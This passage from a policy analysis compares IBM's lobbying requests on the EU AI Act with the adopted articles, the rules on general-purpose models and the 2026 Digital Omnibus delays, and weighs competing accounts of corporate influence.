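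IBM then turned to how the law would work in practice. In September 2024, *IBM unveils new Digital Policy Agenda for EU policymakers* (Leclerc, 2024) presented a six-part programme for the new Commission and Parliament, beginning with "trusted AI". TechFinitive's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative* reports that IBM wanted the EU to support companies' compliance efforts, protect open AI development and promote risk-based regulation worldwide. IBM also warned that restricting who may take part in setting standards would weaken Europe's competitiveness.

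IBM made its most specific request since the vote in the German lobby register. In Lobbyregister's *Praxistaugliche nationale Implementierung des EU AI Acts* (2026), an entry on the practical implementation of the Act in Germany, IBM welcomes the law and what it calls the fair distribution of liability between the developer of an AI system and the company that puts it on the market. It asks that the harmonised European standards be largely identical to those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It also calls on the Commission and its AI Office to start discussing the codes of practice soon, so that companies can implement them in time.

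When standards match across countries, a company that sells in many of them can reuse much of the work it does for one market in the next. IBM had asked for globally recognised standards in 2020, and in 2021 it wanted standards to come before the Commission's own specifications, so its support for international standards is one of its most consistent positions. The drawback is that committees working for a world market do not write their standards around EU law. An ISO standard may describe good management of AI risks but omit something the Act requires to protect fundamental rights, which the European version would then have to add.

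IBM's German subsidiary registered this request in June 2024 and kept it active until 24 June 2026. Its Bundestag entry of 2 July 2026 no longer lists the AI Act as a separate project. Under the heading of EU digital policy, the subsidiary asks for open source as the first choice, evidence-based impact assessments for new laws and an "open and collaborative" strategy on standards.

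## How the final law compares with IBM's requests

Ten requests in IBM's 2021 submission can be compared with provisions of the adopted Act. In the 2024 text, the legislators granted three in full and five in part, and refused the other two. The July 2026 amendments later gave IBM the longer deadline it had requested.

| IBM's request in 2021 | Adopted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude "building block" tools from the definition of an AI system | Article 3(1) has no exclusion for tools | Refused |
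| Cover only software whose outputs its developer cannot fully predict | Article 3(1) covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs | Partly met |
| Stop classing every human resources application as high-risk | Employment stays on the high-risk list, but Article 6(3) exempts some minor uses | Partly met |
| Replace "free of errors" with vetting to industry standards | Article 10(3) requires data free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Partly met |
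| Drop the duty to let users "fully understand" a system | Article 14(4) says "properly understand" | Met |
| Treat a customer that makes a system high-risk as its provider | Article 25(1) does so | Met |
| Never treat suppliers of tools, models or data as providers | Article 25 releases the original provider but obliges it to help; makers of general-purpose models are providers under Article 3(3) | Partly met |
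| Let the Commission write common specifications only after asking for a standard | Article 41 requires a request first | Met |
| Delete the authorities' power to request source code | Article 74(13) keeps it as a last resort | Refused |
| Allow more than 24 months before the high-risk rules apply | Article 113 gave stand-alone systems 24 months and systems built into regulated products 36 | Partly met in 2024, met since 2026 |

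Some of these rows matter more than others. The legislators gave up little by replacing "fully" with "properly", whereas the definition of the provider determines which company does the compliance work.

### Suppliers and customers

IBM got most of what it wanted on who counts as the provider. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the provider's duties, even if it started from a general-purpose system. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. A bank that turned an IBM tool into a loan-scoring system would have to handle risk management and the conformity assessment itself.

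Article 25 also requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and give it the information and technical access it needs. IBM's amendments did not make this help a legal duty. The original provider is exempt only if it has clearly specified that its system must not be converted into a high-risk one, which a company that sells to banks and employers could hardly do without losing business. Firms that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its provider on the help they will give. The Czech industry confederation had wanted such agreements to be compulsory in only one narrow case.

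The Act does not give makers of general-purpose AI models any of the exemption IBM wanted for suppliers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market counts as a provider under Article 3(3).

### Smaller changes to the high-risk rules

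IBM gained only a limited exemption for hiring software. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system in a high-risk area if it poses no significant risk and either performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as performance at work. Most tools that score or rank applicants do this, so they stay high-risk.

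A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but must document its reasons before sale and register the system. IBM wanted distinctions by use case. The Act largely leaves these to the Commission, which must publish guidelines with practical examples.

The European Commission's *Article 10* addresses IBM's complaint that no developer could comply with the rule on training data. It keeps the words "free of errors" but qualifies them with "to the best extent possible". It does not adopt IBM's proposed measure of industry standards, so an authority can still object that a developer could have done better, even if it matched its competitors' usual practice. The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to what IBM requested. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its "relevant" capacities and limitations, and only "as appropriate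 and proportionate".

The final law also follows IBM's request on the order in which the EU writes technical rules. *Article 41* requires the European Commission to first ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard. The Commission may write its own specifications if those bodies decline, deliver late, or produce a standard that neglects fundamental rights or departs from the request. IBM had mentioned only the case of an inadequate standard, so the Commission has slightly more room to act than the company wanted.

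IBM wanted to delete authorities' power to access source code, but legislators kept it. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets three conditions: authorities must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess conformity, and show that tests and documents have not been enough. Only the last condition is new, since the 2021 draft already contained the first two. The article also gives authorities full access to documentation and training data where their tasks require it.

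### General-purpose AI from draft to draft

The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. This suited IBM, but it left suppliers unsure whether the high-risk rules might apply to them. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed a clarification that came closer to IBM's request than any later official draft. Placing a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act, and whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would become its provider.

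France, which held the presidency next, moved the text away from what IBM had requested in May 2022 by proposing to apply several of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Council's position of December 2022 kept the principle but left the Commission to decide later how those requirements would apply. This moved the text partly back towards IBM's requests, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* attributes the change to an intense push by large technology companies to shift compliance onto "downstream deployers".

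ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council adopted its position, and the debate in the Parliament changed quickly. In March 2023 the two rapporteurs proposed adding systems that write complex texts without human oversight to the high-risk category. This would have been the sharpest departure from IBM's view. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that it would make many harmless activities high-risk. The Parliament dropped the idea, and in June it adopted separate duties for foundation models. Their providers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

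The June text was milder than the March proposal but still conflicted with IBM's position, because it regulated models before anyone had chosen a use for them. In October the trilogue negotiators considered going further, with a top tier of "very capable" models subject to regular outside checks. France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments' position would have given IBM more or less what it wanted, but it did not prevail.

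The final Act regulates the models themselves, in Articles 51 to 55. Bommasani and colleagues count 25 requirements in the chapter on general-purpose AI, most of them duties to give information to authorities or to companies that build on a model. Only one requires public disclosure, of a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. By default, a model is in this group if its training took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). By outside estimates, eight models from seven developers met this criterion in August 2024, none of them IBM's.

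The threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, regardless of how the model is used, so it conflicts directly with precision regulation. Its commercial effect on IBM is much smaller than that conflict suggests. *EU AI Act* (Friedrich, 2025), a slide presentation by an IBM executive, lists Granite models with up to 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A Granite model of that size would therefore need about 49 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly three times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The Llama model exceeds the threshold because it has about twelve times as many parameters.

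IBM also benefits from the exemption for open models, since it releases Granite under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. Many of the duties do not apply to openly licensed models unless they carry systemic risk. But Article 25 requires suppliers to have a written agreement with the makers of high-risk systems, and its exception for open-source tools expressly excludes general-purpose models. On this wording, IBM would still need such an agreement if it supplied Granite to a customer for a hiring system.

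Legislators did not adopt IBM's later suggestion to differentiate between business models, at least not in the way that would have helped IBM most. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the AI Office may designate a model as systemic on grounds other than computing power, including how many business users it has. Selling to companies instead of consumers therefore does not protect a provider from this designation.

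### The evidence that IBM influenced the text

IBM proposed exact wording for several articles, including a limit on the definition of AI, a formula for vetting data sets and a sentence exempting suppliers. None of this wording appears in the final articles. Lawmakers therefore did not copy these passages directly, but IBM may still have influenced the ideas behind them.

Where the final law resembles IBM's submission, there is usually a more ordinary explanation than lobbying. The Act's definition of an AI system follows, almost word for word, the one the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in November 2023. The conditions in Article 41 closely match those in the EU's 2023 regulation on machinery. The objection to requiring error-free data was obvious to anyone who had worked with large data sets.

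Many others made the same requests. In 2021 BSA, whose members include IBM and Microsoft, asked the EU to refine the definition of artificial intelligence. Uber objected, almost exactly as IBM did, that the draft classed all AI systems used in employment as high-risk instead of assessing them case by case. According to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology", which is nearly the wording IBM used in 2021. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT.

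IBM published its position before most of these companies took theirs to the negotiators, and it may have helped make the argument familiar. But IBM's early request is weak evidence that it caused the outcome, especially since larger lobbyists later repeated the request to the people drafting the text.

Documents about those other lobbyists are far more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers from Google and Microsoft through requests to the Swedish government, and describes a 134-page document in which Meta set out its own wording beside that of the three institutions. On 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported the tiered approach, Microsoft sent member states an updated paper responding to it. The US government sent suggested edits in August. Nothing comparable is on record for IBM, and *Byte by byte* does not name the company. The papers on the trilogues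 came from a single government, so IBM's absence from them does not show that it sent none.

The known drafting history of the exemption in Article 6(3), for example, does not link it to IBM. The Parliament first proposed letting companies notify authorities that a system posed no significant harm. The Commission then offered a compromise with three conditions, which the negotiators accepted in principle in late October 2023, despite a critical opinion from the Parliament's own legal service and a protest by more than a hundred civil society organisations. Microsoft is on record as supporting the Parliament's version. IBM had wanted something similar two years earlier.

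### Competing accounts of who won

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies undermined the Act. It says they had unequal access to senior Commission officials, who held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. It also shows that drafters made changes companies had asked for. For example, Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the Act gives independent auditors no right to examine the most powerful models.

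Corporate lobbying probably weakened the rules for general-purpose models, but it did not prevent them. *Byte by byte* came out before the final deal, and the companies lost on several points it describes. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, but the Act kept it in another form. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a public summary of training data and a policy on copyright. The maximum fine for makers of general-purpose models rose from 2% of worldwide turnover in the Parliament's text to 3% in the Act.

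A study from Peking University gives a different account, in which smaller European firms achieved more than multinationals. The events of late 2023 lend this some support. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded that year, would produce a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both governments therefore had a domestic reason to resist strict rules and, unlike any American company, a seat in the Council. If this account is right, IBM benefited from arguments that others made more effectively.

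The start-ups and the large American companies are hard to separate, though. Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of Mistral's major investors. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the start-ups' campaign as support for the large American companies, while the start-ups could reply that they were defending their own business. Both may be true, since start-ups and large companies that train models want much the same law.

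The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the rules for general-purpose AI depart from a truly risk-based approach. If he is right, IBM lost its central argument, whatever it gained in the articles on data and standards. The 10^25 threshold supports his case, because a model can cross it without being used for anything dangerous. Defenders of the rule can point to faults that only a model's maker can repair, which is a good reason for the duties, but accepting it means rejecting IBM's premise.

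### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

IBM accepted the new rules for general-purpose models once they applied. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, oversaw a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards are ready. On 4 September 2025, a month after the duties took effect, Friedrich told a conference in Oslo that IBM "is an early signatory" to the code. Meta had publicly refused to sign. The commitment was probably less demanding for IBM, since the code's safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk.

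Friedrich was less satisfied with the standards for high-risk systems. He warned that some might be late and that many drafts were too complex for industry to implement. He suggested that market surveillance authorities provide guidance, and noted that changing the deadlines would require a new law. The Commission proposed such a law eleven weeks later.

The European Parliament (2026) passed that law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The two sets of rules now start 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force, compared with the 24 months that IBM had called too short.

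The reasons for the delay closely resemble those IBM gave in 2021 for a longer deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites late standards and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. IBM's forecast was correct, but legislators did not need reminding of it by 2026 because the standards were missing. According to Cooley, industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the timetable.

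The Omnibus did not help IBM on every point. The Commission had proposed that companies relying on the exemption in Article 6(3) should no longer have to register their systems, but the Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in a simpler form. They also specified what a supplier must give a customer that turns the supplier's system into a high-risk one. Under the European Commission's amended text of Article 25, this includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The law has therefore moved further from what IBM requested in 2021 on the division of work between suppliers and customers.

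IBM had objected to a separate authority in each member state, so the Omnibus's change to supervision may suit it better. According to Cooley, the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as finance and law enforcement. An IBM product built on Granite would usually come under this rule, while a bank's own system built on the same model would stay with national authorities.

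The amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, IBM is already subject to these rules, which it opposed in principle. The high-risk rules, which it mostly wanted to adjust, are still a year away.
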